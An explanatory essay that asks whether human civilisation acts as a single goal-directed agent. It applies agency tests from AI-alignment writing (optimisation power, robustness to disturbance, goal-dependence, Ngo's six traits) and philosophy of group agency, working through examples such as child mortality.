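# Human civilisation as a goal-directed agent: the model and its limits

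## The claim that civilisation steers toward a preferred future

Human civilisation is humanity together with its institutions, technology and culture, a connected system that persists as its members are replaced. The collective-agent model describes this system as a single agent with beliefs about how the world works, preferences among possible futures, and actions that follow from both. In the most ambitious version, civilisation looks ahead and steers the universe toward a future with more "fun", in a sense much broader than amusement. Critics of the model accept that people plan but doubt that their plans form a single plan, and they think the course of civilisation is mostly a side effect of billions of people pursuing smaller goals.

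Steering means acting so that the world ends up in a preferred set of states, and correcting course when it drifts away. Whether civilisation steers matters in practice because a civilisation that does should sooner or later correct a harmful long-run trend. Without steering, the trend can continue for centuries even if nearly everyone dislikes it.

Much of the vocabulary comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who developed it to describe how powerful AI systems might behave. Applying it to civilisation goes beyond that purpose. The collective-agent model described here is a reconstruction from the ideas of different authors, and the whole cannot be attributed to any one of them.

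### Consequentialism as a way of choosing

In the theory of agency, a consequentialist is a system that selects its actions by their predicted outcomes, whether those outcomes are good or bad. A burglar who studies a house for a week before breaking in is a consequentialist in this sense. In moral philosophy, consequentialism is instead the view that only results make an act right or wrong. A utilitarian holds that view but is not a consequentialist agent when acting on impulse.

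A traveller must reach a wedding across the river by three o'clock. She sets out for the bridge at two, then hears on the radio that it has closed. A ferry would get her there on time if it had room, which she thinks is 50% likely. The road round the lake takes fifty-five minutes and is nearly always clear. She takes the lake road because she expects it to get her to the wedding. If the wedding had moved to a different town, she would have turned the car round. A driver who only follows a written list of turns would stop at the closed bridge. A branch floating down the river gets past every rock and reaches the sea, but it predicts nothing, and its course doesn't depend on whether anyone wants it to get there.

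In a 2021 written dialogue with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky described the idea in general terms as a search for inputs that lead to results, together with a second function that scores the results. The agent looks for an action *a* that makes *s(f(a))* high, where *f* gives the predicted result of an action and *s* scores that result. For the traveller, *s* is 1 if she arrives on time and 0 if she is late, so the ferry has an expected score of 0.5 and the lake road a score close to 1. Yudkowsky's example is a person who gets food in one environment and gets food again when placed in a quite different one. Reaching the same end from different starting points suggests that something inside the person is selecting actions for that end.

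Ngo wondered whether following rules might come as naturally to a mind as pursuing results. Yudkowsky asked in reply why a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer. The world is complicated, so achieving even a simple goal takes complicated behaviour, and a rulebook for achieving it would need an entry for every complication. He suggested that people write rulebooks anyway because they don't trust a bureaucrat to reason honestly from a bare goal. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and funder of AI safety research, added in a comment that rule-followers are easier to reason about and therefore to coordinate with, and that people accept some loss of competence in exchange.

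Laws, contracts and procedures govern much of what civilisation does from day to day, so much of its conduct looks more like following set instructions than choosing actions for their expected results. This complicates the collective-agent model. Any consequentialism at the largest scale would have to lie mainly in how people make and revise those rules.

Cats catch mice from many starting positions, but according to Ngo and Yudkowsky, one may look in vain for the part of a cat's brain that searches for a way to catch the mouse. When the cat misses, small adjustments occur all over its brain, and it later relies on the adjusted patterns without searching again. Yudkowsky warns that someone who inspected every neuron for consequentialism could fail to find it in an animal that plainly hunts. By the same reasoning, failing to find a plan for the species in any one person's head would not refute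 the collective-agent model. But the analogy needs civilisation to have some counterpart to the cat's adjustments. Civilisation cannot practise on its one long-run future the way a cat learns from many missed mice, so it must either learn from smaller, earlier failures or rely on prediction to get that future right.

Yudkowsky also uses "consequentialist" more loosely than the definition above allows. In the same dialogue he lists evolutionary biology beside human intelligence as a case of "strongly consequentialist general optimization", although elsewhere in it he calls evolution's work "pseudo-consequentialist". Natural selection keeps whatever reproduced, without forecasting anything, so it is not a consequentialist agent on the stricter definition. The distinction matters because a civilisation that found good arrangements by trial and copying could look, from a distance, very much like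 one that had foreseen them.

### What "fun" stands for

The word "fun" comes from Yudkowsky's *Fun Theory*, a sequence of essays that sets out a theory of transhuman values, meaning values suited to beings who have outgrown present human limits. He asks how much fun there is in the universe and whether anyone could run out of it. He uses "fun" as shorthand for whatever makes lives worth living, including challenge, novelty, friendship and growth. Pleasure alone is not enough, since a drug that left everyone permanently content and idle would supply a great deal of pleasure but very little fun.

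Yudkowsky ties the theory to a thesis he calls the complexity of value, which holds that the things people care about have many parts and do not reduce to one simple principle. He wants a single word for all of them because nobody can write out the full list each time, and a narrower term such as "happiness" would leave some of it out. A civilisation that kept every human value except the taste for novelty might identify the best hour anyone had ever lived and replay it until the stars went out, which most people would regard as a wretched future.

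The shorthand "more fun" suggests a measurable quantity, but it doesn't specify how to compare futures that differ in kind. A trillion pleasant, nearly identical lives may contain more fun in total than one small, inventive society, but much less variety. An agent steering toward more fun would need some way to rank the two. The claim also becomes empty if "fun" means whatever people turn out to choose, because civilisation would then move toward more fun no matter what happened. It has content only if someone specifies beforehand which futures would count as less fun.

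### How close published writing comes to the claim

*Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022), a dialogue from late 2021, applies the idea of consequentialist planning to plans large enough to change the course of history. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, summarises Yudkowsky's position as being that the simplest way to get such plans is to forecast what might happen, weigh the consequences, anticipate obstacles and search for ways round them, and that a plan made without this kind of reasoning soon goes wrong. If this is right, a civilisation that brought about a chosen future on the largest scale would probably have to do something similar.

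Yudkowsky does not say that civilisation steers toward a preferred future. Near the end of the exchange, he says that groups of people cannot coherently pursue a final goal to the extent that "cognitive and motivational partitioning" keeps them from matching means to ends. Partitioning here means that some people have the knowledge and others have the motives. He does grant that groups with more engineering took over large parts of the world from groups with less. That shows their power, but a group can transform a continent without a settled view of what the continent should be like in a thousand years. His remark about partitioning is conditional, and he does not estimate how divided humanity is, but it counts against using his vocabulary to describe humanity as one agent.

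*Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, comes closer to the hopeful side of the claim. Hardly any ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, it observes, yet aircraft are common because designers aimed at flight. A similarly tiny fraction of possible genomes produce functional wings, and natural selection found them more than once. People in the future might likewise home in on a mostly-great future even if it is a narrow target. The essay compares this to an expedition sailing for an uninhabited island, which is more likely to succeed if the island is large and close, the navigation works and points the right way, and the crew can send out scouting boats.

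I find the comparison helpful mainly for what it takes for granted.

In the expedition analogy, there is one ship, and its crew have already agreed to sail. Whether humanity is united in this way is the question in dispute. Of the two precedents for hitting a narrow target, only the aircraft involved people aiming for it.

On a rival view, civilisation improves without anyone steering it. *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021), an essay on Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar exploration, argues that people are "mostly unconsciously" creating a civilisation that will depend more and more on lifelike machines. It holds that human and technological networks nonetheless grow better the longer they survive, as some function of their complexity. The essay presents this as a strong belief, and it may well be wrong. But it is coherent, so evidence of long-run improvement cannot by itself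 show that anyone steered civilisation.

### Three strengths of the claim, and an ideal

"Civilisation is an agent" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The most modest reading is that one can usefully describe civilisation *as if* it were an agent, much as a journalist writes that the market expects a rate cut. Its defenders still have to show that the description is useful. In remarks that open Shah and Yudkowsky, Ngo questions whether consequentialism is a clear enough concept to predict anything, and asks Yudkowsky for novel predictions as a way to "distinguish crisp abstractions from evocative metaphors". Yudkowsky thinks this is the wrong demand. He says that nobody asked Newton to prove that calculus was powerful, and that the sensible question was whether the planets really behaved as the mathematics required. Defenders of the collective-agent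 model should meet one of these standards, by showing either that it predicts something a description of many separate agents would miss or that civilisation has the structure the model describes.

On a stronger reading, civilisation *works like* an agent, in that processes within it forecast outcomes, rank them, select actions and correct errors, with each process feeding the next. As the cat example shows, these processes need no central controller, but they must be connected, because a forecast that nobody acts on does not help steer civilisation.

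On the strongest reading, civilisation is literally a group agent, with beliefs, aims and decisions of its own that do not reduce to a tally of its members'. A company or a court might meet that description while humanity as a whole does not. Ordinary speech often obscures this difference. For example, "humanity went to the Moon" attributes to the whole species a decision that the United States government made, largely to outdo the Soviet Union.

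All three readings are descriptions, and one can reject them all and still hold that humanity *ought* to act as an agent. The philosopher Toby Ord casts humanity as an agent partly to ask what it should do. Forethought's *Better Futures* is also about an ideal. It distinguishes surviving, which means avoiding near-term catastrophes such as extinction, from flourishing, which means improving the future that follows if humanity avoids them. It argues that work on flourishing deserves roughly the same order of priority as work on surviving, because more is at stake and fewer people attend to it, though progress is probably harder. If civilisation were already steering hard toward the best future it could reach, flourishing would hardly be neglected, so the case for the ideal relies on the description being largely false, at least for now.

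### The argument and its five assumptions

The descriptive claim needs five things to be true:

1. *Common preference:* people taken together rank possible futures consistently enough to give civilisation a direction.
2. *Foresight:* they can predict the long-run results of their actions well enough to choose between them.
3. *Coordination:* they can turn that choice into joint action, so that separate efforts do not cancel out.
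4. *Goal-dependence:* the outcome comes about because people prefer it, so that their efforts would change if it stopped following.
5. *Dominance:* deliberate steering shapes the long-run course of the world more than unchosen forces do.

Common preference, foresight and coordination would make civilisation able to steer. Whether it actually steers depends on goal-dependence and dominance. Goal-dependence fails when wanting an outcome has no effect on whether it happens, as when everyone on a night train wants morning to come. Dominance fails when other forces determine the outcome despite the agent's efforts. A rowing crew that agrees on a landing place, pulls together and adjusts every stroke is an agent, even if the current determines where it comes ashore.

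Because the argument needs all five assumptions, small doubts about each add up. Someone who gave each a probability of 0.8 and treated them as independent would put the probability of all five at 0.8⁵, or about one in three. This figure is only an illustration, because the assumptions are not independent (better coordination would make dominance more likely) and most of them come in degrees. The as-if reading can hold with weaker versions of several assumptions. The literal reading needs more than the five, since a crowd could satisfy them for a while without becoming a group agent.

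In its simplest form, the side-effect objection is that the long-run course of civilisation is like a traffic jam that no driver intended. A thousand drivers on their way to a wedding hear that the bridge is closed, and each sensibly takes the lake road. The road jams and they all miss the wedding. Every driver looked ahead and acted for a purpose, but none was trying to cause the jam. A side-effect can be beneficial, as the jam is for a lakeside café that gains customers. It can also be foreseen, since a driver who expected the jam, or even enjoyed it, still wasn't aiming at it.

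A defender of the model can reply that when a traffic official sees a jam forming and opens another lane, the system has brought its own side-effect under control. That is a fair reply for roads, but to apply it to civilisation as a whole, the defender must find something that monitors the long-run outcome and has the means to change it.

### What "the universe" adds

As a description of what civilisation does now, "steers the universe" is false, because almost everything people have altered is on Earth. Beyond Earth there are some landing sites and machines on other worlds, some probes, and faint radio signals that have travelled a little over a hundred light-years. Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft, is about one light-day away, while the nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light-years away.

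The claim makes more sense if it is about the direction in which civilisation is moving. It then predicts that humanity's reach will keep growing and that what happens within that reach will follow human preferences. Rockets are evidence about the first prediction but provide little evidence about the second. Individual ambition doesn't settle the second prediction either. In Shah and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky remarks, partly in jest, that sufficiently smart people start trying to use science and engineering to take over their whole future light cone, the region that anything starting from here could ever affect. Several people with that ambition but different ideas about what to do with the result would not amount to one agent.

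Distance also makes steering harder. A civilisation can correct drift only if news of it reaches someone who can act on it, and a question sent to the nearest star would take at least eight years to answer. Across the Milky Way, the round trip would take on the order of a hundred thousand years or more. A civilisation that had learned to steer a single planet would have to send its aims with the first ships and trust people it could not consult to keep them.

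## Tests for whether a system is steering

The claim that civilisation steers is informative only if some systems don't, so it needs a test that things can fail. Such a test is hard to write because practically any behaviour maximises some utility function, as Ngo (2020) points out in *AGI safety from first principles*. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for preferred ones. A dropped stone behaves just like a perfect maximiser of a function that rises as the stone gets closer to the centre of the Earth. A stone stuck on a ledge maximises a different function, worth 1 if the stone stays exactly where it is and 0 otherwise.

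A preference for exactly the history that humanity has had would fit civilisation's behaviour perfectly but imply nothing about next year, just as "fun" is empty if it means whatever people turn out to choose. Every serious test needs a way to exclude goals constructed to fit past behaviour. Some tests penalise goals that take too long to describe, while others check what happens when someone disturbs the system or changes the effects of its actions.

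### Whether ascribing goals improves prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that people are justified in ascribing goals to a thing when doing so helps them predict its behaviour. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent and expects it to act on its beliefs and desires. The physical stance instead involves predicting its behaviour from its make-up and the laws of physics.

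*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares describing a system by its mechanism with describing it by its goal. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws give the parabola directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat the room if it is colder than the setting" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple. For the Go-playing part of the program AlphaGo, a mechanical description is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is only four words long and lets us predict a good deal.

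Describing a system as having a goal has to predict its behaviour better than a rival description does. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky gives the example of a coin that always comes up heads. Adding that the coin wants to come up heads doesn't improve predictions. He thinks talk of goals is worth the added complexity when people can still predict the narrow outcome a system will reach, even after disturbing it and losing track of its intermediate steps.

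Orseau and colleagues made the comparison quantitatively, for a triangle moving around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. On the "agent" hypothesis, the triangle is heading for one of the balloons, perhaps with mistakes. On the "device" hypothesis, its next move depends only on its last move and on what is in front of it. Each hypothesis starts with a probability of one half. If *A* is the probability of the observed moves under the agent hypothesis and *D* is their probability under the device hypothesis, then by Bayes' rule the probability that the triangle is an agent is *A/(A + D)*.

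The test classified a triangle that ran in circles for 25 steps as a device, at odds of more than 200 million to one. It classified one that went straight to the magenta balloon as an agent, at about 940 to one. The path didn't have to be efficient, since a triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, still counted as an agent. Another triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. An agent model with a fixed goal explained this path worse than the device model did, but a model that allowed occasional changes of goal explained it far better than either.

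This helps the collective-agent model in one respect, because wasted effort and occasional changes of purpose don't disqualify civilisation as an agent. But the calculation omits the hypothesis that the model's critics hold, that civilisation consists of many agents. To test civilisation this way, someone would have to add that hypothesis and work out how likely our actual history would be if it were true.

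Child mortality offers one possible test of whether civilisation is better described as a single agent or as many. The single-agent model, in which humanity wants fewer children to die, predicts the worldwide fall in child mortality over the past two centuries. The many-agent model, in which parents want their own children to live and governments look after their own citizens first, predicts both the fall and its much later arrival in poor countries. The vaccines and clinics that rich countries fund abroad are evidence for the single-agent model, and they have saved a great many lives, but health aid of all kinds is well under 1% of the world's health spending. On this evidence, the many-agent model predicts better.

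Ngo also argues that the intentional stance works only if we already have a good idea of which goals the system is likely to have. We have this for other people because we have experience of them, but nobody has comparable experience of other civilisations.

### Optimisation power, and the choice of baseline

Yudkowsky's own measure replaces "does it have goals?" with "how small a target did it hit?" Rank all the possible outcomes, find the share that rank at least as high as the one that occurred, and take the logarithm:

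optimisation power = −log₂(share of outcomes ranked at least as high as the actual one)

If the actual outcome is the best of 1,024 equally likely ones, the share of outcomes at least as good is 1/1,024 and the power is 10 bits. Each halving of the share adds one bit, so the second-best outcome, with a share of 2/1,024, would score 9 bits.

The formula requires a ranking of outcomes and a baseline, which gives the probability each outcome would have had without any optimisation. The baseline is obvious for a coin or a card game but not for civilisation, where the choice of baseline can greatly change the answer.

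Roughly 4% of newborns now die before the age of five. If the baseline is a random arrangement of the matter near the Earth's surface, and worlds rank higher the more children in them reach their fifth birthday, today's world gets an astronomical score. Almost every random arrangement is gas with no children in it. For scale, a litre of air holds about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and the chance of finding all of them in the left half of the container is 1 in 2^(2.5 × 10²²), which would score 2.5 × 10²² bits. A living child is a far more specific arrangement of far more atoms, and the world has some 650 million children under five. The score would also have been astronomical in 1800, when about four in ten children died. Modern medicine adds very little to it, because nearly all the bits come from there being children at all.

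Now suppose we rank arrangements by fewest child deaths. Nearly every random arrangement is a haze of gas with no child deaths, so it ranks above the actual world, and the score drops to almost zero.

The second baseline, societies without modern medicine, is more sensible. Suppose their child mortality averaged 40% and varied around that in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A rate of 4% or lower would turn up about once in 6,300 societies, which is a score of nearly 13 bits. With a standard deviation of 8 points, it would be about once in 290,000, or 18 bits. These figures are illustrative, and the gap between them comes entirely from a guess about the far tail of the curve, where no such society has ever been. Someone with good records for 1,000 societies, none of them near 4%, could defend a score of about 10 bits and not much more. The world average scores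 less than one bit against present-day countries, since more than half of them do better.

The choice of ranking matters just as much. Many societies have prized large families, and if societies are ranked by births per woman, today's world comes below nearly every society without modern medicine. It therefore scores close to zero on the same baseline that gave 13 or 18 bits for survival. Anyone who chooses a ranking to favour what has already gone well will always find that civilisation has great optimisation power. Yudkowsky recognises this problem and says that when a mind's preferences are unknown, some of the evidence must be used to infer them, and only the rest can support the claim that there is an optimiser.

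A high score may also be weaker evidence than it seems. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay points out that if any real optimiser would have managed at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against there being one, however unlikely that result was to arise by chance. The same reasoning applies to child mortality. Several rich countries have got the rate below 0.3%, and doctors know how to prevent or treat most of the diseases that kill young children elsewhere. An agent that put child survival first and had the whole world's resources would surely have done better than a global rate of 4%.

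*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a more exact test, used by Tom Everitt and colleagues. They estimate what a system is capable of, work out the best it could do with those capabilities, and then see how much of them it actually uses for the task. By that standard, humanity is much more capable of keeping children alive than it is committed to doing so.

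### Recovery from disturbance

Alex Flint, an AI researcher, tests for robustness instead of improbability. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), he defines an optimising system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so despite disturbances.

One test for whether a system is steering is to disturb it and see whether it still reaches the same outcome. A team of builders sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint passes. If someone knocks down a wall at night, the builders put it back up and still end up with a house. A tree also passes, because it will grow a new trunk if someone cuts it off at the base. Billiard balls in motion fail, because moving one makes them all come to rest somewhere different. A satellite fails too, because it stays in its new orbit after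 a nudge.

Flint's definition counts a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley as an optimising system, though a weak one. A barrier in its path stops the ball, but a system that also includes a robot tasked with getting the ball to the bottom can cope with the barrier. He therefore treats optimisation as a matter of degree, which depends on how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb and how large they can be.

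Flint also asks whether the part doing the optimising can be separated from the part it acts on. It can for the robot and the ball, but not for the tree. He uses this distinction to answer a puzzle that the researcher Daniel Filan had raised for Yudkowsky's measure. Filan asked whether a liver is optimising for wealth, since someone whose liver fails will stop earning money. Flint replies that the person and the economy together form an optimising system, and that there need be no answer to which organ is "the optimiser". Similarly, there need be no answer to which part of civilisation is the optimiser.

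Child survival does show some of this robustness. In parts of southern Africa, HIV drove child mortality up during the 1990s. Drugs that stop mothers passing the virus to their children then helped bring mortality down again. People noticed the disturbance and worked against it, much as the builders did.

But recovery alone doesn't prove that anyone was steering. Europe's population also recovered from the Black Death, over roughly two centuries, without anyone aiming at a particular number of Europeans. Flint accepts this, since he treats goal-directed agents as only a subset of optimising systems. Civilisation could therefore pass his test, as a forest does, without being a goal-directed agent. *Introduction to optimization*, an essay in the same tradition, makes a similar allowance for biological evolution, which is extremely decentralised and has no target written down anywhere, yet plainly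 differs from ordinary random chemistry.

His third measure, retargetability, comes closer to agency. A system is retargetable if a tiny change could give it a new target without making it worse at reaching targets. Altering a few memory cells would make the robot move its ball somewhere else, whereas giving a tree differently shaped leaves would mean editing the DNA in all its cells. Civilisation looks more like the tree. A new law can redirect a country's health service within a few years, but no comparably small change could redirect humanity in the long run, which would probably require changing a very large number of minds.

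### Whether behaviour would change if its effects did

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their way of acting if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is well suited to stopping the water, but it isn't an agent because it would stay put if the pipe were wider.

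The paper's main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the ground is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left gets it with probability 0.30. If the experimenters move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, these probabilities swap. If the mouse goes left once it has had time to learn about the change, then it was originally going right *because* of the cheese. The same applies if the experimenters instead make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

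A system can't adapt to a change that it can't detect or hasn't had time to learn about, so Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes that the agent can take into account from changes made after it has settled how to act. They also allow for adaptation that happens outside the system itself. If a heater began to cool the room, an existing thermostat would carry on as before, so it isn't an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent. Much of civilisation works this way. Vaccination schedules, for example, change only because the people who write them adapt.

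The criterion is close to a formal version of goal-dependence, the fourth assumption behind the collective-agent model, and civilisation sometimes meets it. From the 1950s many doctors advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts. Around 1990, after researchers convinced health authorities that this raised the risk of sudden infant death, several countries reversed the advice. Most parents followed the new advice, and deaths fell steeply. The practice depended on what people thought it did for babies. But evidence against front sleeping had been building since about 1970, so the correction took some twenty years, even though the action was simple, the result was quick and almost everyone wanted the outcome.

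The episode can't show how many agents adapted. Kenton and colleagues' method produces a diagram that marks which variables are decisions and which are the objectives those decisions serve, and the diagram can contain several agents. For sleeping babies, it would presumably identify millions of parents as agents, each with their own objective. Those objectives are alike, but that doesn't make the parents a single agent, any more than it did the thousand drivers on the lake road.

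The test is harder to pass over the very long run. Suppose that a common practice today will do great harm in ten thousand years. To pass, civilisation would have to respond to that fact, which nobody can currently discover. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which builds on Kenton and colleagues' definition, explicitly requires an agent to be able to represent how its actions relate to outcomes. Civilisation has models that do this for vaccines and, less exactly, for the climate, but none for outcomes ten thousand years away.

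*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. It builds on Dennett's idea, scoring a system by how well the hypothesis that the system is pursuing a given goal predicts its decisions. For every level of skill that an agent with the goal might have, the method constructs the most random behaviour that would achieve that level, so as not to assume anything extra. It then picks whichever version best predicts what the system does. The score is how much better that prediction is than guessing at random.

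Suppose a mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time. The best model gives its choices an average log-probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went for the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would score the same, because both patterns are equally unlikely to be accidental. A system that cannot affect the outcome scores zero, as do the guests on the night train who are all hoping for morning.

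One of the paper's experiments used a small simulated world with a cliff. When the goal was enlarged from one square to four, the best possible behaviour scored lower for that goal, because more ways of behaving would have reached it anyway. "A future with more fun", broadly understood, is also a very broad goal. If many histories would have led to some such future, reaching one is little evidence that anyone aimed at it.

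The other result is a theorem that when a decision can affect a later outcome only through some earlier state of the world, a system must be at least as goal-directed towards the earlier state as towards the later one. What people do today can affect the year 12,000 only through the world of 2100. A civilisation steering towards the far future would therefore also have to be steering towards some condition of the world in 2100, and evidence of that should already be accumulating. The reverse doesn't hold, because a government can prepare carefully for the next election and have no aims beyond it.

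### Ngo's six traits

Ngo thinks definitions based on behaviour are incomplete, because a system can try to reach a goal without taking the best actions for it. He instead lists six abilities that pursuing a goal requires, and offers the list as a starting point. Each ability comes in degrees. He says the abilities need not all belong to one mind, so it makes sense to look for them in a group. He doesn't grade humanity on them, and the grades here are rough judgements.

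| Trait | What it requires | Humanity's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understanding that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world | Fairly high |
| Planning | Considering a wide range of possible plans, including long ones | Middling |
| Consequentialism | Choosing between plans by the value of their outcomes | Low to middling |
| Scale | Taking account of effects that are far away or far in the future | Low |
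| Coherence | Being unified in carrying out the plan it judges best | Very low |
| Flexibility | Adapting plans as circumstances change | Middling |

Humanity does best on self-awareness. Statisticians count the world's births and deaths, and climate scientists have measured how much people are warming the planet, neither of which anyone could have done two centuries ago.

Planning is common inside governments and companies, but there is little of it above that level. The United Nations has a target for every country to reduce child mortality to 2.5% or less by 2030. That is a shared goal, but the UN's list of targets doesn't compare alternative routes, and nobody chose it from a range of long-term plans for the species.

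Ngo remarks that individual people are far from fully consequentialist, since they also respect constraints on how they may act. A satellite navigator that sends drivers round a traffic jam is consequentialist to a limited extent. Humanity is more so, because some governments estimate the costs and benefits of a policy before adopting it, but its reliance on laws and procedures limits how consequentialist it is.

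Civilisation gets a low grade for scale because the trait requires decisions to depend on their effects beyond the next century, and few public decisions do. One exception is the repository Finland has dug for nuclear waste, which is meant to stay safe for about 100,000 years.

Civilisation shows coherence the least of the six traits, and this is the strongest reason to doubt that it is a single agent. Ngo says coherence is the trait most naturally applied to collectives, whose members may have more or less similar goals and may coordinate well or badly. He expects competition between members to undermine it. The parts of a person's body rarely work against each other, but two rival states may each enlarge their armies to keep up with the other, so that both spend more and neither is safer.

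Civilisation is more flexible in some areas than in others. Scientists produced working vaccines against Covid-19 within a year of identifying the virus, partly because many teams tried different approaches at once. Agreements between states are much less flexible. Ngo imagines a system in which many AIs contribute to making a plan, so that any one of them can carry it out but none can rethink it very well. Similarly, an official administering a treaty among 190 countries can carry it out but can't rethink it very well.

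Averaging the six grades would be a mistake, because awareness of a danger doesn't make up for an inability to act together on it. A civilisation could get much better at forecasting without becoming any more of a single agent.

### One history and no laboratory

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate their measure from observation alone. It requires running different policies in the same environment and recording what happens. Civilisation has had only one history, and nobody can rerun it under different policies.

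Even with a spare planet, the test would be hard to compute. Rajcic and Søgaard add a second mouse to the grid, so that each has to guess what the other will do. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other must decide whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, which requires reasoning about the first mouse's reasoning. The standard single-agent diagram no longer works. Methods for handling several agents exist, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. For eight billion people, the calculation is infeasible without drastic simplification.

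Rajcic and Søgaard draw a stronger conclusion, that goal-directedness isn't an objective property and that a measurement of it shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Part of their case is about how finely to describe a goal. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Civilisation's goals are similarly hard to specify, since concern for children, the need for a healthy workforce and a wish to win elections might all lead a government to build the same clinics. This is a real difficulty, but some descriptions are still better than others. The three motives would lead to different policies if, say, machines did all the work, and a government that then closed its children's clinics would reveal that it had built them to keep the workforce healthy.

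Another response is to look inside the system. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that behaviour alone is not enough to detect agency, because circumstances can prevent an agent from doing what it is capable of, and because systems that behave the same way can work very differently inside. Internal evidence also has limits. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, but their classifiers did no better than chance at identifying the task from a network's internal numbers. Civilisation is easier to inspect in some ways, since governments publish budgets and keep minutes. Whether those records reveal a shared aim depends on what counts as a collective intention.

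Researchers don't agree that a single decisive test is possible. The essay *We are confused about agency* compares agency to biological life, which takes many forms through many mechanisms, and argues that there is no reason to expect one elegant theory for agents with limited reasoning ability. A critic replies in the comments that the flaws in the present theory suggest a much better one can be found. If the essay is right, the tests will keep giving different results for borderline systems such as civilisation.

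For limited outcomes such as child survival, civilisation partly passes Flint's test, because it recovers from some disturbances, and Kenton and colleagues' test, because people change their approach when they learn that it isn't working. It also has several of Ngo's traits to a moderate degree. It does worse on Dennett's test, because a description with many agents predicts the same facts and more. Optimisation power can't settle the question until someone justifies a ranking and a baseline. Orseau and colleagues' calculation would need a hypothesis that it doesn't yet contain, and MacDermott and colleagues' measure would need experiments that nobody can run. Civilisation has not yet passed any of the tests for the long-run future, the collective-agent model's main subject.

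## Group agents, and whether humanity is one

An outside observer often can't tell one agent from many agents who want similar things. Philosophers who study group agency look instead at how the group works from the inside. They ask how people must organise themselves before the group, and not just each member, can be said to believe or decide something. Two friends who carry a sofa upstairs act together, but nobody thinks they form a third agent. A company is a better candidate, since it can owe money that none of its employees owe and keep a policy that most of them dislike.

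### What makes a group an agent

The best-known account comes from *Group Agency* (2011), by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. As *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) summarises it, an agent needs representational states (such as beliefs), motivational states (such as desires or preferences), and the capacity to process both and act on them. List and Pettit hold that each condition is necessary and that the three together are enough. They think companies, trade unions, governments, political parties, churches and universities can all meet them.

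In *Five elements of group agency* (2023), Pettit argues that a group agent, like any agent, must be able to keep pursuing its goals when circumstances change. He imagines people on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. They act jointly and succeed, but they aren't a group agent. Nothing about the group determines what it would have done if there had been a life raft, or if the child had been in danger on a crumbling cliff, and one can only guess what such helpful people would have come up with. A lifeguard service, by contrast, has standing procedures for new emergencies, or what Pettit calls "a plan, as it were, for making plans".

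Members must also go along with the arrangement knowingly, though not necessarily gladly. Ants don't qualify, because their contributions to the colony are more or less automatic, but someone who takes a factory job to avoid starvation still counts as a member of the company.

The members go along with a voice that speaks for the group. In the simplest version, which Pettit takes from Thomas Hobbes, a single spokesperson announces the group's aims and beliefs and hands out tasks. The announcements settle what those aims and beliefs are, much as an umpire's call settles whether a player is out. If the spokesperson announces that the group intends to build a bridge, and the members act accordingly, then the group does intend to build it. A group with such a voice can make promises, and it can't excuse a broken one by claiming to have misread its own intentions.

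The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argues that people form a "plural subject" when they jointly commit to an action or a belief and all of them know that they have. Unlike two strangers who happen to be walking at the same pace, two people who have agreed to go for a walk are a plural subject, and if one of them wanders off without a word, the other can fairly complain. By this standard, the beach rescuers could be a plural subject for ten minutes without the procedures that Pettit requires.

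The futures researcher Anders Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, points out that if a plural subject needed an explicit agreement, humanity presumably couldn't be one, because nobody can choose to stay out of it. He thinks such an agreement may not be necessary. Even so, common knowledge of a joint project would be hard to establish among eight billion people, most of whom have never heard that they are part of one.

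A firm meets Pettit's conditions easily. Its board sets aims and uses accounts and sales figures to see how things stand, and its employees are contracted to carry out the board's decisions. A state meets the conditions too, though most citizens never chose to join and many would prefer different aims. A market differs from both because it has no body that could be asked to reconsider an outcome. Sandberg observes that even when trade makes everyone richer, it does so because the outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that no trader can do better by changing course alone. The traders needn't have wanted general prosperity or thought about it.

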